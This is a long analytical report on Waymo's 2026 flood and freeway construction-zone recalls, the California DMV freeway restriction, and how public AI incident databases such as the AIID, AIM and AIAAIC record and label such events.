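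In San Antonio, Waymo went further and shut down the entire service. It had opened there only in February, with dozens of cars across 60 square miles. FOX 4's *Waymo temporarily suspends San Antonio operations after vehicle swept away by floodwaters* (2026) shows that the suspension was in force by 21 April. A week later Waymo said it would resume "soon", but on 22 May Claims Journal reported that the city was still without service. Waymo did not mention this pause in its recall report, and the limits described there look more precise than the one it used in San Antonio, where the accident happened.

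During the pause, Waymo kept cars on San Antonio's streets with trained specialists on board to validate the system. This was a sensible way to gather evidence without risking passengers, although Waymo would have learned little about floods from a few dry weeks.

### Atlanta, a month later

On 20 May, 30 days after Waymo had restricted the fleet, a storm hit Atlanta. An empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, and Waymo had to recover it. The company told *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* (AJC, 2026) that the water had delayed "a handful" of its other cars.

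One of the newspaper's own videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was in a Waymo car that evidently had trouble with the same storm. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours, because the car got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church parking lot. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed. It stood in the water for five to ten minutes before it got out on its own.
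- Under a bridge, it took the right lane, where the water was deeper, although cars in the left lane were getting through. An agent had to reverse it again.

Knudsen finished the journey in an Uber with a human driver.

Waymo said the flooding in Atlanta began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. That is a fair explanation of why the weather controls reacted too late, but it also shows their main weakness. They rely on predicting where water will be, and flash floods are the hardest kind to forecast.

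The three stops point to other gaps. Limits written for higher-speed roads would not have kept the car out of a parking lot. Low points under bridges are easy to find on a good elevation map, but whether one floods also depends on its drains, which leaves may have blocked that week. The car was already carrying a passenger when the streets flooded. A company can stop sending out new cars within seconds, but those on the road still have to go somewhere, and Knudsen's car ran into trouble because it was looking for a safe place to stop. Cruise's car did far worse harm in 2023 during the same kind of manoeuvre.

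Knudsen's second stop is the most worrying, if her account is right. The San Antonio car had detected the water and slowed. A car that enters a flooded road at normal speed has probably not recognised the danger, so software that made cars stop instead of slowing down would not have helped. Waymo seems to have accepted this, since it told the newspaper it would work on the cars' ability to "detect and avoid" flash floods. It did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would handle flooding from a cause other than weather, such as a broken water main.

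An NHTSA spokesperson, quoted by EVwire, said the agency knew of the Atlanta incident, was in contact with Waymo and would act "if necessary". No federal restriction is known to have followed.

### Whole cities at a time

After its cars got stuck in Atlanta, Waymo also paused service in Dallas and Houston as a precaution. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* added Austin to the list, and service in San Antonio was still suspended. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) put the total at six by 25 May. Waymo had also just taken its cars off freeways everywhere because of construction zones.

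| Area | Pause began (2026) | Reason | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | By 21 April | Flood swept a car into a creek | Still paused on 22 May |
| Atlanta | 20 or 21 May | Cars stuck in floodwater | Still paused on 21 May |
| Austin, Dallas, Houston | By 21 May | Severe weather | Paused on 21 May |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 18 November | Storm, with cars stuck | Running again before 23 November |
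| San Francisco Bay Area | 23 November | Forecast of storms and very high tides | No return date announced |

Waymo had already paused its entire Bay Area service in December 2025 because of a flash flood warning and later restarted it, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The April recall was supposed to let Waymo close only the dangerous roads and keep the rest of a city open. Waymo's continued citywide pauses suggest that it did not trust these narrower limits in a severe storm, with good reason after what happened in Atlanta.

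The Bay Area storm of 18 November shows that a company can have little time to react even when it is watching the weather. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck but does not protect those still on the road. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. By that afternoon, there were reports of one car disabled at a junction on Bayshore Boulevard and another blocking traffic on Oak Street.

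On Oak Street, water spouting from manhole covers had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that were still passable. Stopping was much safer than what the San Antonio car had done, but it left other drivers, and any fire engine that needed to get through, stuck behind the car. A final remedy that only teaches cars to stop would cause more blockages like this one, unless the cars also learn to turn around or Waymo's remote staff can move them quickly.

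The storm is evidence that the recall covered only part of the flood problem. The car on Oak Street did stop, so that incident was not a recurrence of the recalled defect.

Five days later, Waymo acted sooner, stopping all Bay Area rides from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the worst of the weather. It cited storm forecasts and king tides, the highest tides of the year. San Francisco's mayor and other officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), so the pause probably prevented fewer rides than it would have in an ordinary week. Stopping service in advance avoids leaving cars caught mid-trip, but this flood was unusually easy to prepare for because anyone can look up the tides months ahead. KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026) gave no date for the return of service.

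### The missing final remedy

NHTSA did not accept the April limits as the end of the matter. In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA put its demand for an amended report under the heading "Remedy Not Supplied". (The letter gives 1 May as the date of Waymo's original report, although the published version carries a submission date of 6 May.)

The letter sets no deadline for the amended report. It includes a reminder that Waymo must file the usual progress reports, eight quarterly and then three annual. In an ordinary recall, these show how many owners have brought their cars in for repair. They are of little use here because every affected car received the new limits on the first day. The important information is how often cars have encountered deep water since then and what they did, but the letter contains no request for it.

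No amended report or date for a final software fix is known for the flood recall. Waymo did file an amended report for its freeway recall, which it decided on more than six weeks later, describing the new software and giving the date freeway driving resumed. On 10 November, Hawkins (2026) wrote in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that Waymo was still working on the flood fix and had removed many of the roads with the highest flood risk from its operating area. This may restate what Waymo said in May, so it is weak evidence about the state of the work in November.

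Waymo has not announced that it has lifted its road and weather restrictions, and it would be hard for outsiders to notice if it had. The letter does not require Waymo to publish which roads it closed or how much rain closes them, and a passenger on a low-lying road in the rain would have no way of knowing that it had been off limits in April.

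## Waymo on freeways, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders soon notice when Waymo's cars stop using freeways, but they can hardly tell which low-lying roads the company has closed to its cars. Waymo opened freeways to the public in November 2025, relying on evidence from employee trips, closed-course tests and simulation. It stopped using them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and returned that summer with new software. In the autumn its cars drove into closed lanes again, and in November the California DMV ordered them off the state's freeways.

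Most of the spring dates below come from Waymo's amended recall report, and most of the autumn dates come from press accounts of a later recall.

| Date (2026) | Event | Freeway driving afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a closed work zone in Phoenix | Open |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same | Open |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the entries | Restricted in Phoenix |
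| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | Open there |
| 19 May | The committee meets again | Halted in all markets |
| 1 June | Waymo's Safety Board asks for more information | Halted |
| 8 June | The board decides on recall 26E035, for 3,871 vehicles | Halted |
| 16 June | New software begins to reach the cars | Halted |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways | Partly open |
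| 29 June | The last driverless car gets the software | Partly open |
| 29 July | The press reports the return | Open |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight times | Open |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software again | Open |
| 9 November | Three cars enter closed lanes near Burlingame | Open |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break | Open |
| 11 November | The DMV restricts Waymo's permit | Barred in California |
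| 17 November | Waymo announces a pause in its other markets | Halted in all markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles | Halted in all markets |

### Thirteen entries on three days

The six cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed. Road crews had planned the closures, so Waymo could have known about them before its cars arrived.

The Field Safety Committee began a series of meetings the day after five of these entries. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures. The restriction covered only Phoenix, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

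A local restriction made sense if the problem was local, for instance if Waymo's maps lacked the Phoenix closure schedule. But the cars had also failed to act on the signs in front of them, and Waymo's freeway cars in other cities used the same driving system. Four weeks later, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off the adjacent lane and into active construction.

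At least one car had passengers when it entered a Bay Area work zone. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes a robotaxi that sped through the roadworks in May with a San Francisco couple inside and police in pursuit. The trade site SelfDrivingCars360 dates a passenger's video of such a chase to 19 May, so the car was probably one of the seven.

On 19 May the committee halted freeway driving everywhere. SelfDrivingCars360 lists the affected markets as San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. If Phoenix belongs on that list, Waymo had already lifted at least part of the April restriction there.

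Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* counts 13 entries into work zones, all on three days, and reports no collisions or injuries. Because the cars share their software, the number of entries depends partly on how many cars pass a closure before somebody notices the problem. Waymo did not give locations for the seven Bay Area entries, but if they all happened at one closure, the software made the same mistake seven times. Waymo could then have prevented most of them without improving how the cars drive, by warning the rest of the fleet after the first car went in.

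### Two causes and a six-part remedy

Waymo left the cause field blank in its recall report, as it had in its report on flooded roads, but it described two failures elsewhere in the document. Sometimes the car did not recognise the construction zone, and at other times it "inappropriately" prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo attributed the Phoenix entries into construction zones to the first failure and the Bay Area entries to one or both.

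Waymo did not name the other hazards, but they could include debris or a vehicle drifting out of its lane. Driving software commonly chooses between paths by giving each one a penalty and taking the path with the lowest. In an invented example, staying in the lane behind some debris has a penalty of 10, and entering a closed lane has a penalty of 100. If the software is 90% sure that the neighbouring lane is closed, the expected penalty for entering it is 90, so the car stays in its lane and brakes. If the software is only 5% sure, the expected penalty is 5, and the car swerves between the cones. Waymo has not published how its software makes the choice.

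In the same example, engineers could have ranked the options badly by setting the penalty for entering a closed lane at 8 instead of 100. The car would then enter the lane even when it was certain of the closure. Raising the penalty fixes this, but helps much less when the car barely recognises the closure. At 5% certainty, engineers would have to set the penalty above 200 to keep the car out. With a very high penalty, the car may brake hard in fast traffic for a few stray cones on the shoulder, which is dangerous because a driver following at 65 mph covers about 95 feet every second.

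The remedy in the amended report has six parts. The purposes in the table are inferred from Waymo's short descriptions.

| Change | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| Better handling of planned closures by the company | Keep cars away before they reach a closure |
| Better recognition of construction zones | Keep cars out when they meet one |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other hazards | Keep cars out when something else is in the way |
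| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a zone | Limit the harm after a mistaken entry |
| Better response to emergency vehicles in the same situation | Let police control a car that has entered |
| More help from remote staff | Get the car out |

Half of these changes matter only after a car has entered a closure. Including them is sensible, since no company can be sure that its cars will recognise every closure. Slowing down helps a great deal because a car at 25 mph has about 15% of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph. Waymo probably improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles because of the police chase in May.

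But the lower speed and the better response to police both depend on the car detecting a possible construction zone. A car that failed to detect any of the cones would continue at full speed and respond to police as it did before the changes.

### The committee and the board

Waymo divides safety decisions between two internal bodies. The Field Safety Committee reacts to events on the road. It can narrow the approved scope of operation, as it did here, or order an early software fix, as it did for school buses in October 2025. The Safety Board decides whether a problem is a safety defect that requires a recall.

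The arrangement lets Waymo stop its cars before it has settled the legal question. The committee halted freeway driving one day after the Bay Area entries. The board first reviewed the issue on 1 June, asked for more information on how the cars performed around construction zones, and decided on a recall a week later. If the committee had needed to wait for the board, the cars could have stayed on the freeways for almost three more weeks.

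Once the cars had stopped, though, the board had less reason to hurry. NHTSA's letter dates Waymo's report 12 June, within five working days of the board's decision. But by 8 June the committee had known about the Phoenix entries for seven weeks. Arguably, six cars driving past closure signs were enough to establish a defect in April, which would have started the deadline then. NHTSA is not known to have made that argument.

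Waymo did not state in its reports which of the two bodies approved the return to freeways. The committee had ordered the halt to last until the company found and addressed the root causes, so it probably also judged whether that had happened. Waymo told regulators what it was doing, according to The American Bazaar, but there is no sign that it needed outside approval. In this first halt, Waymo itself decided to stop driving on freeways, assessed the repair and decided to resume.

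### June or July

According to the amended recall report, Waymo "began to resume" freeway operations on 25 June. The press article *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, almost five weeks later.

The two dates probably refer to different stages of the same return. "Freeway operations" can include empty cars, cars with a specialist at the wheel and trips for employees. Waymo had also opened freeways gradually in November 2025, starting with some of its riders. Its statement to NHTSA that operations had begun to resume in June could therefore be true even if most passengers were still travelling on surface streets in July. Waymo has not publicly confirmed this explanation. If it is right, the halt lasted 37 days according to the recall report but about ten weeks for many riders.

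Two versions of the same form show Waymo's change from an interim to a final remedy. Asked how it had corrected newly built cars, Waymo first answered that they operated "using the latest scope of operation". In July it answered that they received the latest software. The interim remedy addressed safety around construction zones by keeping the cars off the freeway, while the final remedy relied on how they drove.

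Waymo first returned cars to freeways only nine days after it began installing the new software, when some cars had not yet received the update. It presumably sent back only updated cars, but it published no test results.

A late return would also mean that the remedy appeared to work for less time. Waymo's count of new entries begins on 1 October. By then, the fleet had driven on freeways for 98 days if it returned in force on 25 June, or 64 days if it did not do so until 29 July.

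### Closed lanes again

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, citing the recall documents, that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted by Wilkins. The word "exposure" suggests that the update helped cars plan routes around known closures, but it may have done less for a car that had already reached the cones.

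Three days later, three cars drove into lanes on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, that cones marked as closed.

The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280, a routine procedure called a traffic break, so that a crew could clear debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a driverless Waymo car approaching the line of stopped cars near John Daly Boulevard. It edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and paused. Officers closed the gap, and the car returned to its lane. Rivers adds that the car had briefly driven onto the shoulder. A video of the scene drew more than 3.3 million views.

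Sources give different dates for these last two events. Potter puts the Burlingame entries on 5 November and the traffic break on 6 November. Rivers, citing the recall documents, gives 9 November for Burlingame, and Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reported on Wednesday 11 November that the traffic break happened on Tuesday. KQED also placed both events in that week. The later dates are more likely, and they mean the DMV acted within two days of the Burlingame entries.

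### The DMV's reasons and conditions

The DMV added the freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November, using its new power to act immediately against an imminent hazard, and announced it six days later. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that Waymo's cars kept driving into active construction zones where there were workers, vehicles and equipment. He said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the entries of 18 May, and that the traffic break also contributed to the order.

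The DMV probably treated November differently from May because those earlier measures had failed. In May, it already had the power to restrict Waymo's permit, it knew about the problem, and more cars had entered closed lanes on a single day, but there is no sign that it issued an order. It seems to have trusted Waymo to handle the problem in May and to have lost some of that trust by November.

Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that Waymo's driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, according to Potter. It has given no timetable. Its conditions cover more than the new federal recall, which concerns closed lanes. Waymo could therefore complete the recall and still have to stay off California's freeways if, for example, its cars did not yet handle traffic breaks well enough.

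It is less clear how much testing the DMV still allows. KQED reported that the restriction covers testing as well as commercial service, but Waymo told Paoletto that it planned to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. Both accounts can be true if the DMV banned only driverless tests, which would fit its finding that "driverless freeway operations" were the hazard. Waymo needs some kind of freeway driving in California to show that it has solved the problem on the roads where it occurred.

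Waymo itself chose to pause freeway driving in its other markets, which it said would give it time to "evaluate our performance". It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It can return to freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin without asking the DMV. Doing so before it has satisfied California would be hard to defend, because a car that misreads cones in Burlingame will probably do the same in Miami.

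### Two recalls on one day

On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 over closed freeway lanes. Its interim remedy is to keep its cars off freeways, and as of 30 November it had no final remedy.

The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, which runs its Jaguar cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* notes that the recall left out the newer vans, which use the sixth-generation system. The November recall covers both generations and, apparently, the whole driverless fleet, so older hardware alone doesn't explain the problem.

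The other recall that day concerned people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the accounts suggest that the car stopped correctly, lost sight of the officer and drove on. The fix would be to make the car keep following an instruction when it can't see the person who gave it.

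Waymo finished that software update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, and is not known to have restricted the cars in the meantime. It handled the two faults differently, probably because it had working software only for the hand-signal fault. Waymo can also remove freeways from its cars' routes, but the hand-signal fault would be hard to avoid that way because an officer can start directing traffic at any junction.

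### Waymo's speed in spring and autumn

Waymo had been through all of this in May, but only part of its response was faster the second time.

| Time taken | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| From the first counted entry to a halt in all markets | 38 days | Up to 47 days |
| From the last group of entries to a halt in that area | 1 day, by Waymo | 2 days, by the DMV |
| From the last group of entries to the defect report | 25 days | 10 days |
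| From the last group of entries to new software | 29 days | None after 21 days |

Waymo reported the defect much sooner in the autumn than in the spring. It had no new software by the end of November, but this is not yet a sign of delay, since new software took 29 days in the spring.

Waymo was slower to impose restrictions. In the spring, the Field Safety Committee began to restrict freeway driving, though only in Phoenix, after six entries. In the autumn, the cars stayed on the freeways through eight entries in 37 days while the company worked on an update. After the three Burlingame entries, the DMV acted before Waymo announced a halt. Waymo might have stopped the cars itself a day or two later, but in May it had taken only one day to do so.

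Waymo had more reason to act quickly in October than in April, because an entry in October suggested that the repair for a known fault had not fully worked. In Waymo's defence, eight entries over five weeks look less alarming than seven on one day, and each may have seemed to have its own explanation. Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated".

Waymo could have kept its cars off freeways only at night, when road crews often close lanes because traffic is light, instead of halting freeway service completely. If, hypothetically, 80% of closures and a quarter of passengers' freeway trips happened at night, this limit would have avoided most closures while affecting one freeway trip in four. There is no sign that Waymo tried this before the DMV barred the cars altogether.

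### Whether the June remedy failed

The Burlingame cars again drove into lanes that cones marked as closed, much as the Bay Area cars had in May. The June remedy was supposed to make cars recognise construction zones and prioritise them over other hazards, but it did not keep the cars out in at least these three cases.

The traffic break differed in that there was no construction zone and the barrier consisted of moving patrol cars. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the remedy, as Waymo described it, would not have applied on an open stretch of Interstate 280. The incident provides little evidence about whether the repair worked, but it suggests that Waymo defined the problem too narrowly.

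The eight earlier entries are harder to classify. Waymo defined the new defect as driving in "closed freeway lanes" instead of "construction zones", and crews or police can close a lane for other reasons, such as a crash. The new wording may therefore describe a wider problem. Engineers may also have fixed the specific errors behind the spring entries, and the cars then made new errors with the same result.

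Reported entries per day did not fall after the remedy. Waymo's cars made 13 in the 188 days from the public opening in November 2025 to 18 May 2026, or one every 14 days, and 11 in the 138 days from 25 June to 9 November, or one every 13 days.

The number of entries per freeway mile may have fallen. Waymo seems to have added Austin to its freeway markets between the two halts, and its newer vehicles had joined the Jaguars on the freeways. Entries per mile fell by about 42% if Waymo drove twice as many freeway miles a day as before, but rose slightly if its mileage did not change.

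Nobody outside the company can tell which of these possibilities is correct, because Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage. Both counts may also be too low. In the spring, the committee considered "other events" that Waymo did not list, and the autumn count starts only in October. Since several cars can enter the same closure, one badly marked work zone could change either rate considerably.

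NHTSA could try to settle the matter with a recall query, as it is doing for school buses, but it is not known to have opened one on the June freeway recall.

### Waymo's reply

Waymo has stressed that its cars hit nothing and injured nobody in the closed lanes, which is true of all 24 reported entries. This suggests that the cars kept reacting to obstacles after entering, even if they had misunderstood the lane.

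But 24 entries are too few to show that the behaviour is safe. By the rule of three, 24 entries without a collision are consistent with a risk as high as about one collision in eight entries. Many of the entries came in groups, probably at the same closures, so they provide even less information than 24 separate ones would.

At the autumn rate of 11 entries in 40 days, the chance of at least one collision in the following 40 days would have been 75% if the risk per entry was 12%, and about 10% if it was 1%. The record up to November is compatible with either risk. Many of the possible collisions would have been with cones or parked equipment, so a severe injury was less likely than a collision, and the public figures alone do not prove that such an injury was likely. Waymo could have made that argument to the DMV, but it is not known to have asked for a hearing.

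The DMV's decision was still reasonable. The people most at risk were road workers on foot, who had not chosen to take part in Waymo's service and relied on the cones to keep traffic away. The restriction meant longer trips on surface streets for Waymo's passengers. The company had also already had one chance to fix the fault in its own way.

In a statement quoted by Wilkins, a Waymo spokesperson also said that the data confirm the company is making roads safer. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it cannot resolve the DMV's concern.

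### Evidence for a second reopening

To show that a new repair works, Waymo needs to count how many closed lanes its cars encounter and how many they enter. If the fleet encountered 200 closures a night in the autumn, it would have encountered 8,000 in 40 days and entered 11, or about one in 730. To show with 95% confidence that new software is ten times better, the fleet would have to encounter about 22,000 closures without entering any. That would take the whole fleet 110 nights, and a test fleet a tenth of the size about three years.

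Waymo can speed this up considerably by seeking out closures. Crews plan many of them in advance, so test cars with a specialist ready to take over could pass several in a night. Waymo can also build work zones on a closed course and vary the signs, the cone spacing and the hazard in the next lane. These tests should include layouts that its engineers did not use to develop the fix.

The specialists would have to record their interventions carefully, because if they take over whenever the car drifts towards a cone, it will never enter a coned-off area, however poor the software is. Waymo would need to use the car's data to estimate what it would have done without each intervention, and count likely entries as failures. If Waymo reported only actual entries to the DMV, the figure would mostly reflect how attentive its specialists were.

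## AI incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of harms involving any kind of AI, lists the 13 closed-lane entries behind Waymo's June 2026 recall as a single incident. Its other incidents range from wrongful arrests after face recognition to fraud with cloned voices. Similar collections include AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. All three rely mainly on news coverage and other public documents, and nobody is required to report to them.

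### Editors and language models

Sean McGregor, an AI researcher, began work on the AIID in late 2018. Anyone can submit a news article or other document, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. By June 2026 the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, had himself made 825 submissions, and the next largest total, 157, belonged to "Anonymous", according to eDiscovery Today (2026).

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself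 down.

For cars, this definition is broader than the federal crash reporting order's. Atherton and McGregor treat an unsafe manoeuvre, a blocked road or interference with an emergency crew as an ordinary incident, so the AIID can include the school bus and closed-lane cases.

Editors group all articles about an event, along with any later lawsuit or recall, under one numbered incident. If the same system causes similar harm again for similar reasons, they can file the new event as a "variant" of the first.

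AIM works very differently. The steps in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include no human editor:

1. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 events a day involve AI.
2. Two OpenAI language models sort these events into incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which plausibly could, and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the majority decides the event's label.
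3. Another model reads three of the articles and writes a title, a summary and labels, such as the type of harm.
4. The software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The public cannot yet submit incidents to AIM, though the OECD is building a way to do so.

AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. That origin may explain why it collects controversies as well as incidents. Anyone can propose an entry under their real name. AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash, according to its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*.

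| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | The public and editors | Language models, from news | The public, after review |
| What counts | Harm and near harm | Harm and plausible future harm | Incidents and controversies |
| Size | Entry numbers up to at least 1825 | About 18,100 in October 2026 | More than 1,000, in an undated count |

The AIAAIC figure comes from beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* and is probably old. AIM includes hazards and, as the Waymo cases show, can split one story into several entries, so its much larger total does not mean that it finds ten times as many harms as the AIID.

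### One flooded car in three records

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1544* (2026) describes how a flood swept a Waymo car into Salado Creek in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. Atherton created the entry on 18 June, 59 days after the flood and six weeks after the submission date on Waymo's recall report. The OECD's AIM entry, *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis in U.S. After AI Fails* (2026), is dated 12 May and concerns the recall.

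| | AIID | AIM | Recall report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | None reported | "At least one" | Not mentioned |
| What the car did | Detected the water, then drove on slowly | Failed to "properly detect and stop" | Detected the water, then drove on slowly |
| Speed limit | Not given | Not given | 40 mph |
| Change to limits | Waymo restricted operations | Waymo is restricting high-risk areas | Weather controls and changes to maps |
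| Cause in the software | Not given | A "glitch" | Blank |
| Miles driven | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The language model seems to have fabricated the injury in AIM's entry. Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the car was empty and nobody was hurt. According to AIM's explanation of why the event counts as an incident, also written by a model, no accidents had been reported. The entry is still labeled "Physical (injury)", so a researcher who used AIM to count people hurt by robotaxis could get too high a number.

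The AI Incident Database (AIID) entry is accurate, and its most useful feature is a link to the recall report. Without that link, a reader would learn that Waymo "restricted operations" but not that the restrictions depended on the weather and the road. Unlike a federal crash report, the entry has no field for whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

An engineer looking for similar failures would get little help from the entry. The AIID's software suggests three "similar incidents" by comparing texts: Pony.ai's suspension after its 2021 crash, a Cruise car that drove away from police, and a Tesla that hit a parked fire truck. None of their titles mentions water. The entry also leaves out the other Waymo car, which GovTech reported got caught in high water in San Antonio about two weeks earlier.

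### Thirteen entries, one incident

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* (2026) groups all 13 of the spring's entries into closed lanes, across two states, under the date of the first. The database's *Incident 1300* groups at least 19 school bus violations in Texas under 4 December 2025, the date Reuters reported on them, although they had begun in August.

AIM divided the school bus story differently. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Community Disruption and Safety Incidents in the US* (2025) covers both the Atlanta violation and protests about noisy robotaxis in San Francisco. A second entry, the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025), covers the school bus incidents and a car that drove into a police standoff. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate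 event. A long investigation can therefore produce many entries about the same incident.

Grouping is reasonable in an archive that people read, since 19 nearly identical entries would make the others hard to find. But it means readers can't judge a repair by the number of entries. If Waymo's software update had cut the Austin violations from 19 to one, the AIID would still have counted one incident.

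### What gets into the news

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. Because the chances multiply, a type of incident with a 90% chance of passing each filter reaches the database in 53% of cases (0.9⁶), and one with a 70% chance does so in 12%. The framework rates a fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator is investigating as very likely to reach the database.

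Less serious robotaxi incidents often don't appear in incident databases. By September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Waymo* page listed 19 incidents, going back to 2016. Waymo counted 183 driverless crashes with a reported injury through June 2026. Many of those were other drivers' fault and might not qualify for the database, but the gap is still large. The number of reports attached to an incident also has little to do with its severity. The death of Kit Kat, a well-known cat in San Francisco's Mission District, has seven reports, while an incident in which a Waymo car reportedly struck a child near a school in Santa Monica has two.

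Researchers who use the databases describe the same bias. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors, and warned that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from all three databases. It found that the databases favour sudden, alarming events over slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, and that none of the 1,331 incidents included a child's own account.

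The databases don't record how much people use each system, which makes a rise in incidents hard to interpret. The AIID added fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Globaia, which cites Stanford University's AI Index. AI may have become more harmful, but people may also use it far more, journalists may write about it more, and editors may add entries faster. The OECD compares incidents with all AI news and notes that their share has fallen. That share depends on what journalists choose to cover, so it doesn't measure the risk per hour or mile of use.

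### Labels and causes

The AIID classifies technical causes using its own scheme, "Goals, Methods, and Failures" (GMF). *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives insufficient training data as an example of a failure cause in this scheme. Labellers have to work from public information, though. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that two car collisions could get the same labels for harm and cause even if the cars had misinterpreted different things in different surroundings. An engineer would need to know those differences to decide between new software and a new operating limit.

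For example, the school bus entry has the machine-assigned label "Lack of capability or robustness", which would suit almost any robotaxi failure. Waymo had identified a much more specific problem in its recall report, a conflict between waiting for the bus and getting out of its way.

That label comes from a risk classification developed at MIT, which a language model applies to AIID incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as often as two independent experts agree with each other. If, for example, two experts choose the same label for 75 incidents out of 100, the model would differ from the consensus on about 25. In January 2026, TIME reported that the approach had yet to be fully validated.

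Such errors matter most when a label has legal meaning. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies 26% of incidents as involving "high risk" systems under the EU AI Act and another 5% as involving prohibited ones. A model assigned these labels from press reports, and a regulator would need much more information to do so. The repository also labels about half of all incidents as intentional and lists making deepfake videos as the most common purpose of the systems involved. Limits on where a system may operate would do little to prevent fraud by someone using a video generator as designed.

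### Whether an entry ever changed a limit

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains the AIID's purpose by comparing AI with aviation, which became safe because people studied its accidents. He argues that AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them. By that standard, the best evidence of the AIID's success would be a company that changed its product after reading an entry.

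There is no publicly known case of an AI incident database leading to a change in a product, a company's policy or an operating limit. McGregor's list of achievements includes press coverage, research and influence on standards, but no altered product. He was writing partly to attract donations, so he had a strong reason to mention one.

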